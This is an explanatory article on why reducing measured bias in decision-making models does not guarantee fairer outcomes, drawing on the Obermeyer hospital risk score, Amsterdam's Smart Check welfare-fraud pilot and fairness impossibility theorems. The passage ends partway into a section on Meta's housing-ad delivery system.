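# Why removing measured bias from an AI system does not guarantee the intended societal outcome

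## Bias metrics and the steps between them and social outcomes

Organisations such as hospitals, banks, welfare offices and employers use software to help decide whom to treat, lend to, investigate or hire. The software uses data about a person to produce a score or recommendation, and someone then makes the decision. Developers usually build such software by fitting a statistical model to past records. Those records reflect past inequalities, so the model can serve one group worse than another even if nobody intended it. This is commonly called algorithmic bias, and the movement to measure and reduce it is a little over a decade old.

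The basic tool for measuring bias in an AI system is the fairness metric, a number computed from a model's outputs that compares how the model treats two or more groups. Debiasing means changing the data, the model or its outputs so that a chosen fairness metric improves. People usually debias a system to improve a societal outcome, such as who gets hired, treated, housed, investigated or given credit. But the metric can improve while the inequality they wanted to reduce stays the same or grows.

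### Measuring bias

An invented example is enough to define the main metrics. A school district has a model that predicts which students will fail a course and recommends them for tutoring. Suppose we know, for 100 students in group A and 100 in group B, who would fail without help. (In practice nobody knows this for the students who get the tutoring, which is a problem in its own right.)

| | Group A | Group B |
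|---|---|---|
| Students who would fail without help | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, recommended for tutoring | 40 | 16 |
| Students who would pass anyway | 50 | 80 |
| Of these, recommended for tutoring | 10 | 16 |
| All students recommended | 50 | 32 |

Demographic parity requires the tool to select the same share of each group. With R = 1 for a recommendation, Y = 1 for a student who would fail, and G for the group, the condition is P(R=1 | G=A) = P(R=1 | G=B). Here the shares are 50% and 32%, so the tool does not meet this condition. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes a looser version that American employment regulators use, the 80% rule, under which any group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The tool would fail that as well, since 32 is 64% of 50.

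Equal opportunity requires P(R=1 | Y=1, G), the selection rate among people who should be selected, to be the same for both groups. Here, those people are the students who would fail. The tool recommends 40 of 50 in group A and 16 of 20 in group B, or 80% of each, so it meets this requirement. The false positive rate, P(R=1 | Y=0, G), is the share of people who should not be flagged that the system flags. It is 10 of 50 in group A and 16 of 80 in group B, or 20% in both. A false positive does little harm when it leads to an hour of tutoring and much more when it leads to a fraud investigation.

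A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the predicted trait equally often, whichever group they belong to. In an example from University of Toronto lecture slides, about 40% of people with a risk score of 40% should have the trait, in every group. The tutoring tool is badly miscalibrated if we treat a recommendation as a high score, because 40 of the 50 recommended students in group A would actually fail (80%), compared with 16 of 32 in group B (50%).

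The tool therefore passes two tests and fails two when judged on the same 200 students. This happens because the groups have different base rates, with 50% of students failing in one group and 20% in the other. When base rates differ, an imperfect tool generally cannot pass all of these tests at once. This conflict matters for Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model.

Each metric also has its own gaps. An organisation can satisfy demographic parity by choosing qualified people from one group and an equal share of random people from the other, as the Toronto slides point out. Manish Raghavan, a computer scientist who examined 19 vendors of hiring software, similarly told Fortune (2019) that recommending more people does not guarantee recommending the right ones. Equal opportunity takes the record of who deserves what as given. Kusner and Loftus use the example of a lender that approves equal shares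 of the disabled and non-disabled applicants who would repay. If employers discriminate against disabled people, fewer disabled people can repay, and the metric does not capture this unfairness.

Bias metrics are also subject to statistical noise. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, shows that the usual practice of comparing one number with a fixed threshold raises false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. In the table above, only 20 students in group B would fail, so if the tool had missed two more of them, its detection rate for that group would have dropped from 80% to 70%. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size. These make the measurement more reliable, but they still measure only the system's outputs.

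### Removing bias

*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), a review of the technical literature, sorts debiasing methods by where they intervene. Developers can change the data before training, by giving some records more weight or by resampling to change the proportions of groups. They can change the training itself, by adding a penalty for unfairness to the quantity that the model minimises. Or they can leave the model alone and change its outputs, for instance by lowering the score at which a student in group B gets a recommendation. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025), a study of how programmers use ready-made fairness code, found that 44.8% of the GitHub projects it examined intervened in training and 37.9% in the data.

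Deleting race or sex from the data does not work well as a way to remove bias. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning (2023), explains that many innocuous features correlate slightly with group membership. Having visited Pinterest, for example, correlates weakly with being female. One such feature reveals little, but a model can combine many of them, such as the sites in a browsing history, to reconstruct the deleted attribute and make much the same decisions.

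According to the GitHub study, developers generally check whether debiasing has worked by recalculating the bias metrics. The word "guarantee" has a similarly narrow meaning in this literature. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a proposed template for documenting debiasing methods, counts a method that offers a fairness guarantee as having failed if it cannot meet the chosen fairness constraint. This is a reasonable engineering standard, but the guarantee covers only the constraint, not the social outcome.

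### From outputs to outcomes

The case against expecting more than that rests on three premises.

1. A fairness metric describes a model's outputs, sometimes in combination with recorded facts such as who repaid a loan.
2. What happens to people depends on the outputs and on further steps: whether an organisation uses the tool, whether staff follow its advice, whether the resulting action does any good, and how people behave afterwards.
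3. Those further steps can run differently for different groups.

Equal outputs do not entail equal outcomes, because outcomes also depend on what happens after a system produces its outputs. The standard mathematics of prediction leaves these later steps out. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that it usually assumes that actions based on a prediction cannot influence the predicted outcome. Real uses often violate this assumption. In their example, a prediction that a student will drop out may prompt a school to step in and make dropping out less likely. Effects can also build up over time. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) surveys work showing that meeting a fairness criterion at a single moment often fails to secure fairness later and may even amplify discrimination.

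The argument depends mainly on the third premise. If every later step ran at the same rate for everyone, equal outputs would produce equal outcomes and the argument would not matter in practice. Whether the rates differ, and by how much, is an empirical question for each setting.

The tutoring example shows what is at stake. Suppose now that the two groups have equal need, and that the district's old model recommended 50 of every 100 students in group A but only 30 of every 100 in group B. The share of a group that benefits is a product of three rates:

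benefit = recommended × followed × helped

"Recommended" is the share of the group that the model selects, "followed" is the share of recommended students who attend tutoring, and "helped" is the share of attending students whose results improve. With the old model, 80% of recommended students attend and half of those improve, in both groups. Group A's benefit is 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.20, and group B's is 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.12. The district debiases the model so that it recommends 50 of every 100 students in each group, which satisfies demographic parity exactly. The table shows four possible outcomes after this change, with group A's figure first in each cell.

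| After debiasing | Recommended | Followed | Helped | Benefit per 100 students | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later rates stay equal | 50% / 50% | 80% / 80% | 50% / 50% | 20 / 20 | none |
| No new places for group B | 50% / 50% | 80% / 48% | 50% / 50% | 20 / 12 | A ahead by 8 |
| Same tutors, more students | 50% / 50% | 80% / 80% | 50% / 20% | 20 / 8 | A ahead by 12 |
| Group A buys private lessons | 50% / 50% | 60% / 80% | 50% / 50% | 15 / 20 | B ahead by 5 |

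When the later rates stay equal, debiasing has the effect the district hoped for. In the next row, most of group B attends a school with 24 tutoring places. Thirty recommendations were already enough to fill them, so increasing the number to fifty leaves the gap unchanged. In the row after that, the school admits all 40 students who want to come but hires no more tutors. Each student gets less attention, fewer improve than before the change, and the gap grows from 8 to 12. In the last row, some families in group A ignore the recommendation and pay for lessons elsewhere, as they did under the old model. Group A was ahead by 15 to 12 under that model, and equalizing recommendations puts group B ahead.

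In the example, if the followed and helped rates for group B hold steady, raising its recommended rate from 30% to 50% raises its benefit by two thirds. For that increase to achieve nothing, or to do harm, a later step has to change in response, as it does when places run out or tutors have less time for each student. The district could also have equalised the rates by levelling down, cutting group A's rate to 30%, which closes the gap but helps nobody in group B. Saying that debiasing does not guarantee the intended outcome is therefore a much weaker claim than saying it has no effect. Debiasing can work completely, partly or not at all, or it can do harm, and a fairness metric alone cannot show which of these has happened.

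### A score that was accurate about cost and wrong about health

A bias metric can mislead if it compares the model's outputs with the wrong thing. The best-known case comes from American hospitals, which run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because the programmes are expensive, hospitals use commercial risk scores to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools cover roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

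Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained one such tool's scores for primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The patients included 6,079 who were Black and 43,539 who were White. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically for the programme. For those between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the patient's own doctor considered whether to enrol them. The tool did not use race as an input.

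This case shows that a tool can pass a respectable fairness test and still be unfair. It does not show a debiasing effort failing, because nobody had debiased the tool. The test was calibration. The researchers checked whether E[Y | R, White] = E[Y | R, Black], that is, whether Black and White patients with the same risk score R have the same average value of some outcome Y. The developers had trained the model to predict medical spending, and the equation roughly holds when Y is spending. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

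The equation fails badly when Y is health. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia. With the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated about $1,800 less in medical costs per year than White patients, so a model that predicts cost accurately will rank a Black patient below an equally sick White one. To explain the lower spending, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and child care, and to distrust and discrimination between patients and doctors. Later work calls this problem label bias, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the tool as its well-known example.

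The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models on the same data, each with a different target. Among the patients each model ranked in the top 3%, the Black share was 14.1% when the target was total cost, 21.0% for avoidable cost, and 26.7% for the number of active chronic conditions. The three models had similar accuracy by ordinary measures, which is partly why the problem is hard to catch. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable, well-measured stand-in, and that the model would have passed as a result.

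Doctors made the final enrolment decisions for most patients, but this did little to raise the share of Black patients in the programme. Of those enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of risk scores, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference well within chance. If it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health in each band, the share would have been 26.9%.

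The evidence that the bias existed is strong. The researchers had the live tool's scores alongside medical records, and the manufacturer got the same result when it repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients. Working with the manufacturer, the researchers then tested a remedy on stored data, replacing the cost target with an index that combined cost and health. The excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score fell from 48,772 to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Newspapers and textbooks often quote this figure, which is a fairness metric computed from a model's outputs. When the study appeared, the change was planned but not yet in use, and the study did not measure whether more Black patients got care or became healthier as a result.

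### What metrics are worth

Scholars draw different lessons from cases like this one. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that the problem is built into the way computer scientists work. They depend on abstraction, in which an engineer draws a box around a system, describes it by its inputs and outputs, and ignores everything outside. Researchers in fair machine learning mostly draw the box around the model and its data. The paper calls the resulting mistake the framing trap. Engineers want the whole system, including its people, to be fair, but they model only the technical part.

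Selbst and colleagues give the example of a risk score for judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The vendor promises that, at certain thresholds for low, medium and high risk, racial disparity in treatment will not exceed some percentage. But the judge follows the advice only some of the time, which in effect shifts the thresholds, so the promise no longer holds as stated. If she departs from the advice more often for one kind of defendant (selective compliance), the promise may be meaningless. A related mistake, which they call the ripple effect trap, is to overlook how a tool changes the behaviour of the people around it. A judge may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because it comes from a private company. Selbst and colleagues recommend that engineers treat at least one social element, such as the judge, as part of the system along with the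 technology.

Narayanan (2025), a co-author of the field's standard textbook, goes further in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* A category error applies a concept to the wrong sort of thing, as when someone asks what a number weighs. Narayanan presents a dilemma for anyone who asks whether an algorithm is fair. If they mean a statistical property of the algorithm, the question can be answered, but the answer has only a tenuous bearing on harm and justice. If they mean the whole system of decisions, including the institution, its staff and the people it judges, the question matters, but nobody can answer it by studying the algorithm.

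He supports this with a thought experiment about COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that its false positive rate for Black defendants was nearly twice that for White defendants. He argues that even if the reporters had found no disparity, people could still object to jailing anyone for a crime they might commit in future, or to a score that defendants cannot understand or challenge. He calls algorithmic fairness in criminal justice and hiring "a bandage for a bandage". Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows none has allowed an independent test of whether the products predict job performance. A tool could treat every group equally and still fail to predict performance for any of them.

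Narayanan judges the fairness movement to have been "only minimally effective" at preventing harm. He supports this with examples rather than a count, so it is best read as an informed opinion. He also lists a few cases where a fix was possible, to varying degrees. Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool that had a gender bias, and the operators of a British police risk tool changed it after concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods.

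Mullainathan (2019) makes the optimistic case in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* by comparing two of his own studies. In one, he and Marianne Bertrand sent employers fictitious résumés under different names and found that a White-sounding name raised callbacks by 50%. The work took months of faxing and voicemail, and the average result did not show that any particular firm had discriminated. In the other, the health-care study with Obermeyer, the team could in effect repeat the same test on the algorithm hundreds of thousands of times and compare the results by race. After finding the fault, they built a prototype fix, which has no equivalent for a biased hiring manager, and many hospitals accepted their offer of free help in adopting something similar.

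*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove in court. When a company hires fewer women than men, a court must work out why, and the people involved may lie or may not know their own reasons. With an algorithm, investigators can examine the outcome that the developers chose to predict, the inputs they supplied and the data they trained on. They can then attribute the disparity to one of these, or to disadvantages that arose before anyone applied. They can also change one feature of an application and see whether the score changes. All this depends on rules that require companies to keep the data and the models. Without such rules, the paper warns, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now.

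Both works appeared six years before Narayanan's essay, so neither answers it directly, but they contain a partial answer to the framing trap. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that, under proper regulation, investigators could see exactly where a human overrode an algorithm. Investigators could then count the judge's departures from the score, and the step that Selbst and colleagues worry about would become part of the system being measured.

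The two camps agree on more than their titles suggest. Mullainathan writes that better algorithms will not resolve the deep, structural bias in American society, and that the regulation he has in mind does not exist. Narayanan accepts fairness metrics as diagnostics, which may alert people that a whole decision-making system is discriminatory, but he rejects treating them as constraints to satisfy. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* gives an example of diagnostic use. It tests a metric called AEquity on a sample of 1,024 patients, using total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as candidate targets, and reports that the metric can identify the target that produces the least bias. A metric can probably do the most good at this stage, before anyone has settled what the model should predict.

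Narayanan and Mullainathan disagree mainly about priorities. Narayanan fears that work on metrics takes effort away from appeals procedures, tests of whether a tool works at all, and reform of the institutions that use it. Mullainathan thinks a fault that can be found and fixed is worth fixing, even if other problems remain. It would help to know whether small technical fixes delay larger reforms. Many scholars assert or imply that they do, but Narayanan himself concedes that the claim is hard to test.

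## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Obermeyer and colleagues tested their remedy for the hospital risk score only on stored data. The city of Amsterdam also tested its remedy on live cases, using Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. City staff found a bias in the model, and debiasing reduced it in a test. When they ran the debiased model on live applications, a bias appeared in the opposite direction. Most of the public evidence comes from Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom. Data protection law barred the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran Lighthouse's tests themselves and returned the totals.

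### The model and its aim

In Amsterdam, a caseworker checks each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home. Payments may arrive late during an investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first check. It wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and less bias than its staff showed. In an internal document, the city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

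The model used 15 features of an application, such as the applicant's total assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age. They also tried to avoid stand-ins for these traits, such as postcodes. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) describes the risk of using such stand-ins.

The developers combined the features with an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the contributions, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of features. This lets staff see how much each feature raised or lowered a person's score. Applicants who scored above 0.56 went on to further investigation.

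The training data came from 3,400 past investigations of people whom caseworkers had already picked out. Staff had labelled more than half of these people "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The city admitted that the labelling left room for subjective judgement.

The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates, persuaded the developers to drop age and some other variables, but in March 2022 it called for the experiment to stop. It estimated that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent and considered screening everyone disproportionate.

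### Choosing which errors to equalise

The city chose to equalise the false positive share, which is the number of people the model wrongly flags in a group divided by everyone in that group. It argued that needless investigations do harm and that, if some people must bear this harm, it should fall evenly across groups. A guide to bias analysis on Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, similarly states under the heading "proportionality" that investigations burden citizens, so officials should carry them out only when necessary.

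The main alternative was the false discovery rate, the share of flagged people whom the model flagged wrongly. The city rejected it because, in its view, the metric measures the model's efficiency and neglects the overall effect on vulnerable groups. The false positive share is also easier to calculate. A city needs only the results of its investigations and a headcount, whereas for the false positive rate it must also know how many of the people it never investigated had nothing wrong with their applications.

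These measures sound alike but can point in opposite directions. Lighthouse published the following figures for the original model, before any debiasing.

| Original model | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share (of the whole group) | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate (of those not worth investigating) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
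| False discovery rate (of those flagged) | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong.

The base rates explain much of this, and they can be calculated from the table. The false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group not worth investigating. For non-Dutch applicants, the share not worth investigating is 17.68 / 43.88, or 40%, so the base rate is about 60%. For Dutch applicants, it is 13.70 / 25.86, or 53%, so the base rate is about 47%. These base rates measure how often staff labelled cases "investigation worthy" in the test data, not how common fraud is in the two populations. They are many times higher than the 7% that caseworkers flagged in practice.

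The different base rates also limit what the city's chosen metric could achieve. If debiasing had lowered the false positive share for non-Dutch applicants to the Dutch figure of 13.70%, their false positive rate would have been 13.70 / 40.3, or 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants. The model would have been fair by the city's measure, but non-Dutch applicants with nothing wrong would still have been more likely to be investigated needlessly.

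### Reweighting the data

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the people it flagged, with no consequences for those people, to see which flags were correct. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

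The city had also checked its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging more women and more Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted its training data. A model learns by reducing its total error on past cases, and a weight sets how much each case counts towards that total. In the usual version of the method, which Kamiran and Calders described in 2012, developers choose weights that remove the statistical link between group and label. An invented example shows how:

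1. Take 100 past cases from each group. Staff labelled 60 of the non-Western cases and 40 of the Western cases worth investigating, so the overall rate is 50%.
2. If group and label were unrelated, each group would have 50 such cases. Each non-Western case worth investigating therefore gets a weight of 50/60, or 0.83, and each Western one 50/40, or 1.25.
3. The cases not worth investigating get the reverse: 1.25 for non-Western cases and 0.83 for Western ones.
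4. The developers train the model again. In the weighted data both groups have a rate of 50%, so the model gains less from features that mainly distinguish one group from the other.

Amsterdam shifted its weights in the same four directions, but only for Western and non-Western nationality, and did not try to correct other biases. Reweighting changes what the model learns and affects the false positive share only indirectly, so the developers then have to check whether that share has improved.

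The retrained model produced almost the same false positive share for Western and non-Western applicants, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants largely closed. In internal tests, it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved scrutiny. The city wrote in the public Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

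Other gaps did not improve. The gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially, and men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The original model had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and reweighting widened that difference. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had raised the related objection that correcting for migrants as a whole could leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and that the city would struggle to notice.

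### The live pilot

According to Lighthouse, the live pilot ran from June to August 2023, but the city's own pages list an April start. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications. Its flags now had real consequences for applicants, although an enforcement officer first checked whether each flagged case deserved a full investigation.

The reweighted model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also failed at its main task. Investigations rose, and according to Lighthouse, the applications it flagged deserved investigation about as often as those caseworkers flagged.

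The city's own evaluation was more favourable. According to Openresearch.amsterdam's summary, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts may differ partly because they count false positives differently. If a model flags more people and is right slightly more often, the number of false positives can rise while their share of all flags falls. The pilot's stated goal was to reduce that share, but the summary refers to the number, and a lower number is hard to reconcile with more investigations at much the same success rate.

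The sources also disagree about whether the pilot had a control. In the Pulitzer Center account, a human reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse is right, any claim that the model did better than caseworkers relies on caseworkers' results from an earlier period, with different applicants.

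In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. Caseworkers went back to screening applications. The city had measured their bias against women and Dutch nationals but had not corrected it. Applications still had to be screened somehow, and Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, regards the return to caseworkers as a decision in its own right.

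### What the impossibility results prove

The two well-known theorems behind Lighthouse's account of fairness metrics prove something narrower than it claims. Lighthouse presents part of what happened in Amsterdam as mathematically inevitable, comparing fairness metrics to a game of whack-a-mole in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) concerns tools that sort people into flagged and not flagged. Let p be a group's base rate, FPR its false positive rate, FDR its false discovery rate and TPR its detection rate, the share of cases worth investigating that the tool finds. For any group, these quantities satisfy

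FPR = p / (1 − p) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × TPR

For Smart Check, the table implies detection rates of about 59% for non-Dutch applicants and 44% for Dutch ones, and putting these into the formula gives the published false positive rates. Suppose that two groups have different base rates but the same false discovery rate, above zero. The factor that multiplies TPR then differs between the groups, so they cannot also have the same false positive rate and the same detection rate unless the tool finds nobody. The theorem still allows a tool to equalise two of these three measures. For example, it can equalise the false positive rate and the false discovery rate if it detects a different share of cases in each group.

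Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They consider three conditions. The score is calibrated in each group, people who have the predicted trait get the same average score in both groups, and so do people who lack it. Call these averages y for people with the trait and x for people without it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

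p = p·y + (1 − p)·x, which rearranges to x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side is the same, so the base rates must match. The only exception is perfect prediction, with x = 0 and y = 1, where the left side is undefined. An imperfect score therefore cannot meet all three conditions when base rates differ. The paper also shows that a score can come close to meeting all three only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

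Both theorems rule out equality on all of their metrics at once, but they do not imply that moving closer to equality on one metric always means moving further from it on another. Smart Check's numbers provide a counterexample. Suppose the city had kept the original model and cancelled 35% of its flags on non-Dutch applicants at random.

| | Non-Dutch, original | Non-Dutch, 35% of flags cancelled | Dutch, original |
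|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| False positive share | 17.7% | 11.5% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 28.6% | 25.9% |
| False discovery rate | 33.3% | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Detection rate | 59.2% | 38.6% | 44.4% |

Four of the five gaps shrink, and the gap in the false discovery rate stays the same. The policy would be a poor choice because it treats people differently by nationality and misses more of the cases worth investigating. But it shows that the false discovery gap grew after Amsterdam's reweighting because of that particular correction, not because of any theorem. A sufficiently accurate model could reduce all five gaps at once. Neither theorem explains the reversal in the pilot either, since both concern a single set of cases and the reversal happened when the same model was applied to new ones.

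### Why the bias reversed

The excess of flags is the simplest part to explain. Lighthouse suspects that the 0.56 threshold was too low for live use because the training data contained a much higher share of cases worth investigating than the real world does. As a rough illustration, suppose that half the training cases were worth investigating, that the true rate among live applicants was the 7% that caseworkers flagged, and that the two populations differed in no other way. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27. The change in base rate multiplies those odds by 0.07 / 0.93, giving about 0.10. A person at the threshold would then have about a 9% chance of being worth investigating, rather than the 56% implied by the score.

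The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold. However, the threshold is a poor explanation for the reversed bias, because if it stayed the same between the test and the pilot, it cannot by itself account for a difference between them. A different threshold might still have narrowed the gap or changed its direction. The city could check the effect of a higher one from its own records, because raising the threshold would only remove people whose cases staff had already examined. The published totals cover a single threshold, so they cannot show this effect.

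Distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build or test a model and the cases it is later used on, is a better candidate. The applicants of summer 2023 were different people from those of 2021 and early 2022, and the link between their features and their errors may have changed. A change in base rates alone does not explain the pilot result well. The reweighted model had equal false positive shares of 13.7%, which, with the base rates derived above, imply false positive rates of 34% for non-Dutch and 26% for Dutch applicants. If those rates had held while the base rate fell to 7% in both groups, the false positive shares would have risen to 32% and 24%. Non-Dutch applicants would then have fared worse than Dutch applicants, which is the opposite of what happened in the pilot. Something else must also have changed, such as the mix of features within each group.

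Reweighting may also have overcorrected. If part of the original bias was specific to the earlier applicants, a correction of the right size for them would be too large for the next year's applicants. This could explain the reversal by nationality. It explains the reversal by gender much less well, because the developers did not correct for gender and the reweighted model was still biased against men in the test.

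Another city analysis shows how strongly the choice of cases can affect a bias score. In Openresearch.amsterdam's *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning*, analysts shuffled a model's data before dividing it into training and test sets, instead of splitting it by date. The average distance from equal false positive rates fell from 0.40 to 0.16. It rose to 0.31 when they removed from the shuffled data all cases without a prior report, which shows that the mix of cases accounted for most of the drop. Smart Check had the same kind of gap in its data because it learned only from people already under investigation.

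Subjective labels could also reverse the measured bias without any change in the applicants. A flag counts as a false positive when an investigator later judges it unnecessary. If the staff in the pilot cleared Dutch applicants or women more readily than the experts in the earlier test did, the model would appear to flag those groups wrongly more often. This explanation is worth taking seriously because the pilot's pattern matches the one the city had found in its caseworkers' decisions. But the patterns could also match because Dutch applicants and women with nothing wrong may have had files that looked suspicious to both the caseworkers and the model.

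Chance is the explanation that the published data can test most directly. An exact test needs the counts for each group, which Lighthouse has put on GitHub, but a simple calculation shows the rough scale. Suppose the applicants included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women means it wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. If the model in fact treated men and women alike, a gap at least this large would still occur about 15% of the time. If the false positive share for men were 20%, that probability would be about 4%. So the gender gap could be noise, depending on how often the model erred overall. This supports the city's description of its bias analysis as inconclusive and makes the finding that "the bias reversed" less secure than most retellings suggest.

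The totals can therefore help assess whether chance explains the results, and they show that the model flagged too many people. They cannot separate a change in the applicants from a change in the investigators' standards, because both affect the same number. To tell these apart, the city would need several investigators to judge the same files without knowing the applicant's background or the model's score. Random checks would also help, because they show what happens among people nobody suspects. The City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780*, a letter drafted for the city council in 2024, announced a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to find out how far bias plays a role.

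When city staff re-ran parts of the analysis for Lighthouse, they could not reproduce their original split between training and test data, and their new figures for the reweighted model did not exactly match those in the city's bias report. Lighthouse judged the results substantively the same, but the differences were too large to be rounding errors.

### Fairness that does not transfer

One pilot in one city cannot show how common this kind of failure is. Medical imaging offers better evidence because researchers can test many models on data from many hospitals. Yang, Zhang and colleagues did this in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization* (2024), which covers radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology and includes six chest X-ray datasets from around the world. Models that diagnose disease from images can also infer a patient's race, sex or age, and may use these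 as shortcuts in diagnosis. The researchers applied several debiasing methods and compared the models' performance across groups, first on data from the same source as the training data and then on data from elsewhere.

Debiasing closed much of the fairness gap on the original data with little loss of accuracy. In new settings this advantage often disappeared, and the model that had been fairest on the original data was not reliably the fairest. The models that kept their fairness best tended to be those that had encoded the least demographic information, which suggests choosing a model partly on that basis when developers cannot test it everywhere.

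This study makes distribution shift a more credible explanation for Amsterdam, because the same loss of fairness appeared across many models and diseases where a short pilot could not be the cause. It does not identify what caused the loss in Amsterdam. Hospitals differ in their patients, scanners and ways of recording diagnoses, so the study does not separate changes in the cases from changes in the labels. It also used stored images and did not follow what happened to patients.

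Evidence from public services is still limited. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a working public employment system, notes that independent evaluations of deployed systems are comparatively rare in employment and welfare, and that the German research on the subject examined models no agency had used. The audit uses five years of real decisions to compare groups over time and at successive stages of recruitment. Paul de Koning, who managed the Smart Check pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model.

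## Meta's fairness system for housing ads

Amsterdam's developers corrected their model before the pilot began, but the correction did not hold up on new applicants. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, instead corrects the delivery of housing ads while they run. Its Variance Reduction System (VRS), launched in 2023 under a settlement with the US government, repeatedly measures who is seeing each ad and adjusts the balance. An outside reviewer confirmed in 2024 that VRS was meeting its fairness targets in live use. But those targets are based on how often an ad appears on a screen, and when researchers ran their own tests, ads reached about 10% fewer people with the system on.

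### How an auction can skew a neutral ad

Each time someone opens Facebook or Instagram, the ads that target that person compete in an automatic auction for space on the screen. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta uses to rank the ads:

total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

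The action rate is Meta's estimate of how likely a given user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. The quality score rates the ad's text and images. Advertisers generally set only a budget and leave the bidding to Meta, so Meta's software determines the bid, the action rate and the quality score.

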